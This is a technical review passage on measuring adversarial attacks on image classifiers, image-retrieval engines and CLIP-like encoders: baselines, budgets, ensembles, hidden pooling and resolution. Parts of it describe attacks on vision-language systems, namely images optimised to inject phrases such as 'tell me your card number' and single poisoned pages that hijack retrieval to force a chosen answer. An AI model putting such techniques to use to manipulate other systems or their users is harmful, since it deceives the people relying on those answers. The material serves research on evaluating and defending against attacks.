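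In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. Their figures give all four results for a case where the network is the hidden part. The attack takes ten steps with momentum and may change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels.

| Networks used to compute the attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Mean success on four vision transformers |
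|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 99.9% (W) | 22.8% (M) |
| ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks | 99.4% (C) | 54.4% (H) |

The loss from averaging is 0.5 percentage points, the gain is 31.6 and the generalisation gap is 45.0. Vision transformers are a different family of networks from the four surrogates, so this is a demanding held-out test. Several attacks computed on one of these transformers, ViT, fooled it on more than 99 percent of images, so not all of them are simply harder to fool.

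The small drop in success rate probably understates how much strength the attack loses. With a budget of 16 grey levels, the white-box attack is stronger than it needs to be, so it can lose some strength and still succeed. The same happens in the linear model with ρ = 0.25, where averaging over four candidates lowers the score on each by a third, but the attack still counts as a success. Detecting the loss requires a smaller budget or a measure that doesn't saturate.

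### Success rates and their baselines

For an untargeted attack, the success rate is usually the share of adversarial images that the model misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks against 11 defences, including two networks hardened by training on adversarial examples. A plain iterative attack had success rates of 22.1 and 18.6 percent against these two networks. But they also misclassified 22.2 and 18.6 percent of the unaltered images, so the attack had essentially no effect.

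*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids this by testing only on inputs that all the systems under comparison get right before the attack. The same rule suits experiments on preprocessing. Without it, an attack will seem to transfer well to a resolution that makes the classifier worse on clean images.

When the configuration varies at random, each adversarial example has its own success rate. Athalye and colleagues call this rate adversariality and define it as the probability that the model assigns the attacker's chosen class to the example after a randomly drawn transformation. They estimated it with 1,000 new draws for each of 1,000 two-dimensional images and found a mean of 96.4 percent. Before the attack, the model misclassified the transformed images in 30 percent of cases but chose the attacker's class in only 0.01 percent, so a targeted measure needs almost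 no correction for errors the model makes without an attack.

A mean adversariality of 50 percent could come from images that each work half the time, or from a set in which half always work and the rest never do. The standard deviation distinguishes these cases. For the flat images it was 4.4 percentage points. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the mean was 83.4 percent and the standard deviation 21.7 points, because some objects did far worse than the rest. Although the test transformations were new draws, Athalye and colleagues took them from the distribution they had optimised over, so these figures are estimates of C in the notation above.

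### Similarity, ranking and thresholds

Image search and face recognition systems compare vectors called descriptors, so the most direct measure of an attack is how close two descriptors are. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which can be as low as −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Tolias and colleagues want one picture to replace another as a search query, so they aim for a similarity near 1, while an attacker trying to evade face recognition aims for a low value.

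Similarity picks up losses too small to change an answer, but users of a search engine see a ranked list. Mean average precision (mAP) scores such lists. Suppose the database holds two images that are relevant to a query, and the search returns them at ranks 1 and 4:

| Rank | Relevant? | Share of relevant results so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | no | |
| 3 | no | |
| 4 | yes | 2/4 |
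| 5 | no | |

The average precision is the mean of the shares at the relevant ranks, (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If an adversarial query returns the relevant images at ranks 2 and 3, the average precision falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. The mean over all queries is the mAP, which papers often multiply by 100. An attack's effect is the change in mAP from the original queries to the adversarial ones.

The same similarity can accompany different changes in mAP. In one of Tolias and colleagues' tests, the attacker assumed GeM pooling but the system used a different method. The mean similarity was 0.972 under both maximum pooling and R-MAC, a variant that takes maxima over regions of the picture, but mAP fell by 0.5 points under maximum pooling and by 1.2 under R-MAC.

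mAP can also stay the same when the list of results changes completely. If the adversarial query above swaps the two relevant images and replaces all three irrelevant ones, the average precision is still 0.75, although every position holds a different image. Gains on some queries can also cancel losses on others. One of Tolias and colleagues' attacks scored 1.3 points higher than the original queries on a collection of holiday photographs. This is a small error, because the aim was to reproduce the original results.

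A face verification system accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Its operator can choose the threshold by fixing the false-accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold separately for each preprocessing setup, at a false-accept rate of 0.05. An attack succeeds if the system no longer matches the altered photograph to the person.

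Fixing the rate makes setups comparable even if their similarities are higher or lower overall. But the success rate depends on which rate the experimenter picks, because a stricter system has a higher threshold and rejects more pairs, which makes evasion easier. The success rate also doesn't show how far the similarity is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, an attack whose similarity rises from −0.5 to 0.25 because of a different crop still succeeds, although its margin has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.05. Croft and colleagues also report similarities, which matters because many of their success rates are at or near 100 percent.

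### The size of the change

Some attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest perturbation that works. Studies of such attacks report the mean perturbation size, where a smaller value means a stronger attack. That mean depends on how the experimenter counts failures. Suppose attack A fools a model on all ten test images with a mean perturbation of 4, while attack B fools it on only the five easiest, with a mean of 2. If the experimenter leaves out the failures, B looks twice as strong. Reporting the success rate at several budgets avoids this problem.

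Attacks held to the same limit on pixel changes can still differ in visibility. Zhao and colleagues limited every attack to a change of 16 grey levels per pixel and assessed the resulting images with five image-quality scores. Almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than the plain iterative attack. The mean peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for images closer to the original, was 28.1 decibels for the plain attack and 24.2 for CDA, an attack that produces its changes with a trained generator network. That difference corresponds to a mean squared change about 2.5 times as large for CDA. Ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of adversarial images also judged the generator-based attacks to have the lowest image quality.

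An averaged attack might gain its advantage in the same way, by changing more pixels by amounts closer to the permitted limit. Comparing the visible change in the two images as well as the nominal limit would show whether it does.

### Disrupting an output and producing a chosen one

In Wang and colleagues' tests, producing a chosen class was much harder than causing any error. The DeCoWA attack, which warps the image during optimisation, fooled VGG-16 on 98.7 percent of images when any error counted. The version that aimed for a chosen class succeeded on 20.7 percent, even with 300 steps instead of 10. Both versions used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same perturbation budget.

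*Shared Vulnerabilities* recommends testing untargeted transfer with a budget of 4 grey levels, so that general damage to the picture does not explain the errors. It recommends a budget of 16 for targeted transfer, because at 4 the success rate was close to zero for most attacks, making them hard to compare.

The difference is larger still for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) optimised images to make several open models produce one of seven phrases, such as "visit www.example.com". They then used a pretrained network to turn each image into a faint pattern, limited to 16 grey levels, and added it to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots. They asked the models harmless questions about the altered pictures and compared 6,615 answers with those for the unaltered ones.

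| What happened to the answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The wording changed, according to a text-similarity score | 66.4% |
| The content changed substantially, according to a language model acting as judge | 46.6% |
| It contained anything related to the attacker's phrase | 0.756% (50 answers) |
| It contained the phrase itself, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 answers) |

Liu and Lao put the gap between disruption and injection at roughly 90 times, comparing the first row with the third. With the judge's figure for disruption, the gap is about 62 times. Some cases fall between disruption and injection, such as a shipping bill altered to elicit "tell me your card number". The model did not produce that phrase, but it described account numbers and bank details that the original answer had not mentioned.

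These rates do not show that pictures can rarely carry a chosen message. Liu and Lao suspect that their own second stage, the pretrained network, erases much of the phrase, and they cite white-box attacks that controlled the output of another model, LLaVA, at least 80 percent of the time. Their data do show, however, that a 66 percent disruption rate is not evidence that an attacker can dictate what a model writes.

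### Mean, worst-case and joint success

Suppose an averaged attack has success rates of 98, 96, 94 and 40 percent on four configurations. The mean is 82 percent and the worst case is 40 percent. The joint success rate, the share of inputs that succeed on all four, can't exceed 40 percent, because every such input must succeed on the fourth configuration. It can't be lower than 28 percent, because the failures of 2, 4, 6 and 60 percent cover at most 72 percent of the inputs. Calculating the exact rate requires a record of which inputs failed on each configuration.

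The relevant success rate depends on the attacker's situation. If the target is equally likely to use any of the four configurations, the attack has an 82 percent chance of success. If 90 percent of systems use the fourth configuration and the rest are split evenly among the other three, the chance is about 46 percent. If one image has to fool four services with different configurations, the relevant figure is the joint rate.

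Liu and Lao report a mean of 66.4 percent, which is far from the disruption rate for any of the four models. Those rates were 100, 100, 98.6 and 0 percent. The 0 percent was for BLIP-2, whose answers never changed even though the attack had been optimised on it too.

The mean also misleads when the set of models changes. Liu and Lao tested each ensemble's images on the members of that ensemble, and report that disruption rose from 50.0 percent with two surrogates to 66.2 percent with three and 74.7 percent with four. They interpret this as a benefit of larger ensembles. But BLIP-2 belonged to all three ensembles and always scored 0, while the other members scored close to 100. The three means are therefore almost exactly 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and would have been the same if additional surrogates had no effect on attack strength.

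### Comparing attacks on equal terms

The gain from averaging is H − M. It isolates the effect of averaging only if the two attacks are otherwise identical, including in their perturbation budget. Croft and colleagues kept the original settings of three published attacks, so two had a budget of 8 and the third had a budget of 12. They can still compare each attack with its own averaged version, but a ranking of the three would partly reflect the different budgets.

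Computation is harder to equalise, because an attack that averages over ten configurations needs ten times as much per step as an attack on one. Zhao and colleagues found that unequal computation had distorted published rankings. For example, they compared VT, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, with the older DI, which randomly resizes and pads it. VT transferred better from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 (68.6 to 65.4 percent) when it used 20 copies and DI used one, but DI transferred better (76.5 to 68.6 percent) when both used 20.

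Comparing attacks at the same number of steps can also be unfair. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks based mainly on momentum reached their best transfer within about ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other kinds were still improving, so a test that stops at ten steps favours the momentum attacks. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack was stopped too early or has begun to overfit its surrogate.

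Wang and colleagues likewise found that several newer attacks had lower success rates than older ones under common settings. Across 13 models, VMI-FGSM had a mean success rate of 52.7 percent, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reached 36.3 and 39.9 percent. But the two evaluations rank DI and Admix, which blends in pictures of other classes, in opposite orders. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues measured 99.1 percent for DI and 83.5 percent for Admix on VGG-19, while Wang and colleagues measured 71.0 and 79.9 percent on the similar VGG-16. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues gave both attacks five copies and 50 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues' common settings fixed the budget and the number of steps, at ten, but not the number of copies.

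Wang and colleagues also conclude that ensembles with adaptive weights or gradient corrections outperform plain averaging, but their figures hardly support this. Plain averaging over four surrogates had a mean success rate of 66.8 percent. Three of the four methods they name scored lower, at 59.7 to 66.2 percent, and the fourth reached 67.1 percent. These means include results on the four surrogates. On the nine held-out models, plain averaging scored 52.2 percent and the best of the four methods scored 52.6 percent.

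Comparisons of averaged and single-configuration attacks must also use matching surrogate networks, because a better surrogate could make the averaged attack stronger even if averaging had no benefit. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares an attacker limited to undefended surrogates with one who may also choose a defended surrogate. The second attacker lowered accuracy 3.73 times as much on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 2.15 times as much on ImageNet, differences of 12.58 and 4.22 percentage points.

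Finally, the test should use the file the attacker would send. Wang and colleagues note that several studies evaluate images as arrays of continuous numbers. They recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG files first. Otherwise the test skips a step that every uploaded image goes through.

### Testing a defence

A defender needs to know W for the defended system, which requires an adaptive attack that the tester designs with knowledge of the defence and, where possible, computes through it. A defender who adds a new resizing step and tests it with old adversarial images measures M. A low M shows that those images work poorly on the new configuration, but it does not show how well an attacker would do after adjusting to it. Even an adaptive attack can be too weak if the tester optimises it poorly, as happened when ordinary EOT was used against random transformations.

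Researchers can check a white-box attack by comparing it with a transfer attack, which is computed without access to the system. At the same budget, a good white-box attack should do at least as well, so if the transfer attack beats it, the white-box attack was poorly optimised. Zhao and colleagues raise this concern about DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its designers had reported excellent results against adaptive white-box attacks. Yet the transfer attack CDA succeeded on 62.0 percent of images, with changes that Zhao and colleagues describe as within the bounds for which the designers had claimed robustness.

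The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. The plain iterative attack succeeded on 13.1 percent of images against DiffPure and on 78.9 percent against NRP, a network trained to clean up adversarial images. CDA succeeded on 62.0 percent against DiffPure and 3.9 percent against NRP. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to DiffPure removing fine noise and NRP removing the coarser patterns that CDA produces.

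## Image retrieval with hidden pooling and resolution

Image search engines compare descriptors, so an experimenter can measure how far an attack missed its target, not just whether the answer changed. Tolias and colleagues used this to test attacks in which the attacker had the network's weights but did not know the engine's pooling, resolution or whitening. In a final test, the engine ran a network that the attacker had never had access to.

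### A concealed query

Search companies keep the pictures people upload. Google might store them for seven days, according to its help pages as quoted by Tolias and colleagues in 2019. Someone who wants to know whether a private or copyrighted photograph is circulating online therefore has to give the company a copy. Tolias and colleagues propose that the user instead upload a harmless carrier image, in most of the experiments a flower, altered so that the engine computes the same descriptor for it as for the private photograph, the target image. The engine then returns the results it would return for the target, without receiving the target.

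The attack hides the user's photograph better than its subject, though, because the company can still see the results it returned. If a query image of a flower brings up page after page of Notre Dame, anyone who reads the logs can guess what the user wanted.

Other retrieval attacks of the time had an easier goal. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, wanted the engine to return irrelevant images, and almost any descriptor far from the right one will do that. A concealed query has to land on one particular descriptor. Writing c for the carrier, q for the target and x′ for the altered image, the attacker solves:

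minimise ℓ(x′, q) + λ · ‖x′ − c‖²

Here ℓ measures the mismatch between what the engine computes for x′ and for the target q, and λ weights the penalty on visible change to the carrier. The attack relies on x′ looking like the carrier, but the formula doesn't prevent it from looking like the target. There is no perturbation budget, and λ is zero in most of the experiments. With λ at zero, x′ = q would be a perfect solution, but an optimiser that starts from the carrier settles much closer to the carrier than to the target.

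Raising λ shows what a smaller change costs. These are averages for AlexNet on RParis, a collection of photographs of Paris landmarks with 70 queries:

| λ | Similarity to the target's descriptor | Distortion | Typical change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0177 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.0083 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.0026 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.0008 | 7 |

The last column is the square root of the distortion on the usual scale of 0 to 255, assuming that the distortion is averaged over all colour values, as the paper describes. The code that the Visual Recognition Group of the Czech Technical University in Prague released as *Targeted mismatch adversarial attack (TMA)* (2019) divides by the number of pixels instead. If the reported figures were calculated that way, the typical changes are about 20, 13, 8 and 4 grey levels.

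Either way, λ = 0.1 halves the distortion with almost no loss of attack strength. But the main experiments set no limit on distortion, so they cannot show how much strength an attacker under a tight limit would lose by preparing for several configurations.

### What the altered image has to match

An attacker who knows every setting can compare the two descriptors directly. Both have unit length, so the loss is 1 minus their inner product, which is zero when they are identical. If the pooling is unknown, the attacker can average this loss over several candidate pooling methods. In the experiments, the candidates are average pooling (SPoC), GeM with an exponent of 3, and maximum pooling (MAC).

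The attacker can also match something further up the chain, before the pooling happens. One option is the whole activation tensor, meaning every activation at every position:

ℓ(x′, q) = ‖g(x′) − g(q)‖² / (w · h · d)

Here g is the network, w and h are the width and height of each grid, and d is the number of feature maps. Two pictures with identical tensors have identical descriptors under any pooling and any whitening, including methods that depend on position in the picture. However, a picture that reproduces the target's activations position by position tends to show traces of the target, so Tolias and colleagues had to add the distortion term to suppress them. Even then, the target reappeared when they used a known inversion method to reconstruct a picture from the altered image's activations. This did not happen with the other losses.

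As a compromise, the attacker uses activation histograms, which record how often each activation value occurs in a feature map but not where. The implementation divides the activations by the target's largest activation and sorts them into 21 bins between 0 and 1. Each activation counts partly towards neighbouring bins, because hard bin edges would leave the optimiser without a gradient.

Matching histograms covers every pooling that ignores position, because such a pooling gives the same result when the values in a grid are reordered. For example, the grids (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 1, 0) both have an average of 1, a maximum of 3 and a GeM value of 1.91 at exponent 3. Conversely, if two grids of n non-negative values agree under GeM for every exponent from 1 to n, they contain the same values, possibly in a different order. Matching the histogram therefore amounts to averaging over every GeM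 exponent at once, without the attacker having to list the exponents.

The guarantee is weaker in practice. A maximum depends on a single region, which may be one of thousands, so an error in that region barely changes the histogram but passes in full to the max-pooled value. The histograms also treat each feature map separately, so they do not record which activations occur at the same place. CroW pooling depends on this information because it gives more weight to regions where many feature maps are active at once. R-MAC also depends on position because it takes maxima over parts of the image.

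### Results with hidden pooling

The next table gives the results for AlexNet on RParis, with the attack and the engine both at 1024 pixels. The first row gives the mAP of the real queries, and the other rows show how much lower the mAP was for the concealed queries. The attacker's list did not include R-MAC or CroW.

| Pooling in the engine | GeM | MAC | SPoC | R-MAC | CroW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
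| Real queries | 41.3 | 37.0 | 32.9 | 44.1 | 38.2 |
| Loss, attack on GeM alone | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Loss, average over three poolings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Loss, histogram attack | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Loss, tensor attack | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An attacker who assumes GeM pooling loses nothing if the engine uses GeM. If the engine uses SPoC, the attacker loses 4.4 points, or 13 percent of the original score, and the similarity to the target's descriptor falls to 0.909. Averaging over the three poolings reduces the loss under SPoC to 0.1 points, but SPoC is one of the three. R-MAC and CroW are a fairer test because they are not included in the average, and averaging removes between half and three quarters of the loss under them.

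The averaged attack loses no performance under GeM. This result is less impressive because the attacker could change the carrier image as much as necessary.

The histogram loss performs roughly as the theory predicts. Similarity is highest under SPoC, to which every region contributes equally, at 0.999, and falls to 0.985 under MAC. But overall the loss is no better than the short list of poolings. The three poolings on that list have GeM exponents of 1, 3 and infinity, and an image that matches the target under all three is unlikely to differ much from it at exponents in between.

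The collections are too small to rank the losses more finely. The attack mentioned earlier that scored 1.3 points higher than the real queries was a histogram attack on ResNet18 with CroW pooling, which Tolias and colleagues tested on only 50 holiday photographs. There is no reason to expect a concealed query to outperform the real one, so differences of about a point are probably due to chance. With the same network and pooling, the tensor attack lost nothing on RParis and 3.0 points on Copydays.

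### Hidden resolution

When the image size is unknown, the attacker shrinks both pictures to each candidate size, computes the mismatch there and averages the results. The distortion term still uses the full-size picture. According to the group's code, the main set contains 15 sizes, measured along the longer side: every multiple of 50 from 300 to 950 pixels, and 1024. The engine in the tests below used GeM at 1024, 768 or 512 pixels. The last two sizes are not in the attacker's set, but each is close to a candidate. The figures are for ResNet18 on RParis, and every attack averages over all 15 sizes.

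| Size in the engine | Real queries | Loss, GeM attack with blur | Loss, histogram attack without blur | Loss, histogram attack with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 46.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 768 | 48.0 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 512 | 49.7 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 11.9 |

The nearest candidate to 512 is 500, only 12 pixels away, yet the unblurred attack lost 42 percent of the original score. Bilinear resizing may explain the loss. Along each side of the picture, the resizing function in the code computes each output value from the two nearest input values. Resizing from 1024 to 512 pixels averages pairs of neighbours, so output 10 is the average of inputs 20 and 21. Resizing from 1024 to 500 pixels moves the reading point 2.048 inputs at a time, so output 10 falls almost exactly on input 21 and takes nearly all its value from it.

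If the attacker lowers input 20 by 6 grey levels and raises input 21 by 6, the network receives a change of 6 at 500 pixels but no change at 512. Averaging over 15 sizes makes such patterns less likely but evidently does not eliminate them.

Tolias and colleagues deal with this by blurring both pictures slightly before shrinking them, but only while computing the attack. The engine itself does not blur. The blur nearly cancels opposite changes to neighbouring pixels, such as −6 and +6, so the optimiser gains little from them and has to change neighbouring pixels in the same direction. If both pixels rise by 6, the network receives a change of 6 at either size.

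The more the picture shrinks, the wider the blur. Its standard deviation is 0.3 · 1024/s pixels for a candidate size s, or 0.6 pixels at 512 and 1 pixel at 300. The kernel in the group's code is wider than this by a factor of √2 because its exponent has 4σ² where a Gaussian has 2σ², a difference that matters for reproducing the results.

At 512 pixels, blur helped on all four image collections, most of all on Holidays, where the loss fell from 17.1 to 4.9 points. At 768 pixels, it helped on three collections but hurt on ROxford, a set of Oxford landmarks, where the loss rose from 3.7 to 5.3 points. Blur can also hurt at a size the attacker has prepared for. At 1024 pixels, the loss on Holidays rose from 0.6 to 2.4 points. This is probably because the attacker matches blurred pictures while the engine compares sharp ones.

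The attack is still slightly more effective when the attacker knows the pooling. With blur, on every collection, the attack on GeM lost less at 512 pixels than the histogram attack did.

In separate experiments with AlexNet, Tolias and colleagues varied the engine's resolution in steps of 10 pixels. Attacks computed for several sizes clearly beat attacks computed for one. They also tried 15 sizes spaced logarithmically from 262 to 1024 pixels, with gaps of 27 pixels at the small end and 95 at the large end. This greatly improved results for very small images and worsened them for large ones, as expected if success depends on how close the engine's resolution is to the nearest size used in the attack.

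None of these tests changes the resizing method. The blur was introduced because different bilinear implementations give different descriptors, but in the group's code the attack and the search engine resize images with the same PyTorch function. The experiment therefore shows that blur protects the attack against a wrong guess of the image size. It probably also protects against a different resizing library, since both problems come from fine detail, but this is an inference. The code saves each altered image as a PNG file and reads it back, so the results include the effect of rounding pixel values but not of JPEG compression.

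### Whitening and computing time

The attack does not account for whitening, an optional step after pooling. Tolias and colleagues learned the whitening from the Oxford images, added it to an AlexNet retrieval engine and tested the blurred histogram attack on RParis. At 1024 pixels, the concealed queries scored 47.3 and the real queries 47.5, so the unknown whitening barely weakened the attack.

At 768 pixels, by contrast, the attack lost 0.8 points without whitening (from 40.2 to 39.4) and 5.1 with it (from 48.0 to 42.9). Hiding two settings together weakened the attack much more than hiding either alone. Whitening would have this effect because it divides the descriptor in each direction by the usual spread among ordinary pictures, which can enlarge the small errors left by a wrong resolution. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.1 in a direction where descriptors normally vary by 0.1, but it becomes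 1 where they vary by only 0.01. Adding up the losses from tests that hide one setting at a time can therefore give a misleading estimate of their combined effect.

Preparing for unknown pooling and resolution takes more computation, though not a prohibitive amount. On one Tesla P100 graphics card, a plain GeM attack on ResNet18 at a single size took 3.9 seconds per image on average. The blurred histogram attack over 15 sizes took 40.6 seconds. Most of the increase comes from the resolutions, since the 15 versions of a picture together have 6.8 times as many pixels as the full-size version.

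### A network the attacker did not have

For the last test, Tolias and colleagues computed the histogram attack on AlexNet and ResNet18 together, with blur and all 15 sizes, and sent the resulting images to an engine that used VGG16. On RParis, the real queries scored 54.0 and the concealed ones scored 47.4 points lower. On the other three collections, the concealed queries lost between 85 and 92 percent of the score. The attacker could already change the carrier without limit, so a larger budget would not have helped.

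Unlike averaging over poolings, averaging over two networks also weakened the attack against one of the networks included in the average. Against an AlexNet engine on RParis, the loss rose from 1.2 points for an attack on AlexNet alone to 5.5 for the joint attack. Against ResNet18, the loss was 0.8 points whether the attack targeted ResNet18 alone or both networks.

The contrast between 0.5 points for an unlisted pooling and 47.4 for an unlisted network is largely due to whether the attacker has the network's weights. Changing the pooling, the size or the whitening leaves those weights unchanged, so a gradient computed for one configuration remains useful for the others. In the linear model discussed earlier, the similarity ρ is high between these configurations but seems to be close to zero with a different network, at least for this goal. Tolias and colleagues remark that transfer is harder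 here than in classification. A classifier gives the wrong answer as soon as the input crosses one boundary, whereas here the altered image must reproduce the pattern formed by the 512 numbers of a VGG16 descriptor.

The results therefore apply to an engine built on a publicly available network with a few private settings. Keeping those settings secret gives little protection, except perhaps when an unusual resolution is combined with whitening. The VGG16 test is much weaker evidence about private networks, since it used two surrogates and a single target. *QAIR* (2021) cites the poor success of transferred images as a reason for querying the engine. It uses the answers to train an approximate copy of the hidden model, then uses the copy to guide further queries.

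### Attacks on current encoders

AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 are now mainly of historical interest. Many newer systems use encoders like CLIP, which place images and text in the same vector space so a sentence can retrieve a photograph. These encoders are no harder to disrupt when the attacker has full access. *VEAttack* (2025) kept the matching item out of the top ten in 98.5 percent of image searches and 99.2 percent of text searches on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports success rates of 98.9 percent on Flickr30k and 99.4 percent on COCO, a larger collection, counting only the first result.

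Such figures need the baseline correction discussed earlier, because the attack doesn't cause all of the failures. *VEAttack* counts a failure whenever a query's match is missing from the results, while *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) counts one only if the system found the match before the attack. The difference can be large when only the first result counts. Without any attack, an OpenCLIP encoder that Zhang and colleagues tested puts the right picture first for only 48.5 percent of COCO captions.

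Some of these attacks alter the user's query, as Tolias and colleagues did, but to spoil the results. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), a change of at most 4 grey levels made two recent similarity measures return unrelated neighbours for the example queries, while a CLIP model trained on adversarial examples still returned sensible ones. *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) altered the pictures users send to a question-answering system, so that it looked up irrelevant material and gave worse answers.

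Tolias and colleagues left open the problem of the reverse attack, in which someone alters a stored image so that it turns up for the wrong queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. With full access to an encoder called ImageBind, they altered one picture by at most 16 grey levels to move its descriptor towards the average descriptor of 100 captions. The altered picture was the top result for 85.1 percent of 25,000 COCO captions.

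The attack was weaker when the queries were pictures. On a collection of bird photographs, the altered picture ranked first for only 5.5 percent of queries with ImageBind, although it was in the top ten for 87.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to pictures and captions occupying different parts of the vector space. Pictures have an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own captions, and the altered picture reached 0.392 with the captions in general, so it could outrank the correct answer without being very close to any query. Real pictures are much closer to one another than to captions, so the altered picture must be much closer to a picture query to rank first. Success at retrieving pictures with text is therefore not comparable to the near-exact match that a concealed query needs.

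Zhang and colleagues also included image processing in the optimisation: JPEG compression, blur, colour changes, flips, and small changes of position and perspective. The altered picture then came first for 24.6 percent of captions with ImageBind, compared with 85.1 percent for the original attack without any processing. This drop is far larger than any that Tolias and colleagues found for pooling, though here the attacker had a perturbation budget and faced a much wider range of transformations. It is unclear how much averaging over the transformations helped, because the success rate of the original attack on processed pictures is missing. The processing also lowered the share of ordinary searches with a correct first result by an average of 14.1 percent.

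When the attacker did not know the encoder, success depended almost entirely on which encoder the system used. Adversarial images computed on surrogate models ranked first for 76.9 percent of captions with ImageBind and 76.2 percent with an OpenCLIP vision transformer, but for only 0.2 percent with AudioCLIP and 0.1 percent with an OpenCLIP ResNet-50. ImageBind and the vision transformer are probably closely related, since on the unaltered collection their rates of correct first results are 48.4 and 48.5 percent, and their rates for the first ten results are 81.0 and 81.1 percent. High transfer between such similar models is closer to a test of hidden settings than to a test of a hidden network.

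### The same failure on document search

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) ran the closest modern parallel to the VGG16 test. They attacked systems that store document pages as images, retrieve the page that best matches a question and pass it to a vision-language model. The attacker adds one page, altered by at most 8 grey levels, that is meant to be retrieved for one chosen question and produce a chosen answer. The retriever used either CLIP-L, which dates from 2021, or one of two newer encoders designed or tuned for document pages, ColPali and GME. They ran each attack five times with different starting pages.

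The table shows how often the altered page ranked first and, in brackets, how often it ranked in the top five. The white-box figures are averages over three vision-language models.

| Encoder in the engine | White-box attack | Ensemble including this encoder | Ensemble without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 0% (0%) |
| ColPali | 53% (93%) | 40% (60%) | 0% (0%) |
| GME | 73% (100%) | 0% (20%) | 0% (0%) |

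The attack never worked when the ensemble lacked the target's encoder, just as with VGG16. An attack computed on a single wrong encoder also scored zero, so averaging over encoders did not help. But there were only three encoders in total, so the attacker had at most two surrogates, which is very few compared with the ensembles of up to 64 classifiers described earlier.

The ensemble that included the target did surprisingly badly against GME. With only five runs this could be chance, but the form of the loss may be partly responsible. Shereen and colleagues summed the encoders' similarity scores without weights. CLIP-L and GME produce a cosine similarity, which is never above 1. ColPali compares every word fragment of the question with every patch of the page, keeps the best match for each fragment and adds these up, so its score can be many times larger. ColPali's gradient could therefore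 dominate GME's in the unweighted sum, as in the linear example where one configuration responded much more strongly than the other. Dividing each score by its usual range would be an easy way to test this.

A visible message transferred much better than a faint perturbation. When Shereen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a page to suit the question, the page ranked first in every run against CLIP-L and GME and in 60 percent of runs against ColPali. The attacker needed no gradients, because the encoders can read the text on the page. The method mostly failed when one page had to suit five related questions, with drawn pages ranking first about 1 percent of the time.

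Their tests also include a hidden setting absent from the older work, the number of pages the engine passes on. They scored the system's answer by its similarity to the attacker's, with 1 meaning a verbatim copy. Against CLIP-L, an attack prepared for one retrieved page scored 1.00 when the engine passed on one page and −0.05 when it passed on five, because the altered page then came with four genuine ones. Preparing the attack for five pages raised the five-page score to 0.57 but lowered the one-page score to 0.79.

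Resolution receives less attention in this newer work. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes a single 224 × 224 pixel perturbation for use on many images and CLIP-like encoders. To test it on vision-language models that take 364- or 448-pixel images, the paper resizes the perturbation to fit each model. An attacker uploading a file to an unfamiliar service may not be able to do this, so the tests assume an attacker who knows the image size but not the network.

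### Pooling in transformers

Most current encoders are transformers, which represent a picture as a sequence of vectors called tokens, roughly one per patch. Pooling turns these into a single vector. Besides taking the average or the maximum, designers often use just one token, such as an extra "class token" that the network learns to fill with a summary of the picture.

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, derived limits on how strongly each choice can react to a small change in the input. They consider the probability that a change of size ε moves the output by more than σ, and prove that it is at most ε/σ times a constant for the network times a factor for the pooling. With n tokens of d numbers each, the factors are:

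| Pooling | Factor | Value for n = 196 and d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/√n | 0.07 |
| One designated token | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | √min(n, d) | 14 |
| Sum | √n | 14 |

Much of what the theorem measures is the length of the output vector, which retrieval discards. A sum is n times the average, so the two are identical once the engine scales its descriptors to unit length, and any attack affects them equally. Yet in the row for the sum, the factor is 196 times that of the average. The factors are also upper limits, and a pooling with a high limit may not be fragile in practice. The 200-fold gap between average and maximum pooling therefore does not show that average pooling makes a search engine 200 times as robust.

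Experiments with random noise do not settle the question either. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) compares average, maximum and class-token pooling with a method that weights tokens by their relevance to a chosen token, and finds the adaptive method more robust at all noise levels. But an attacker with the gradient would target the tokens with the most weight, which random noise does not do.

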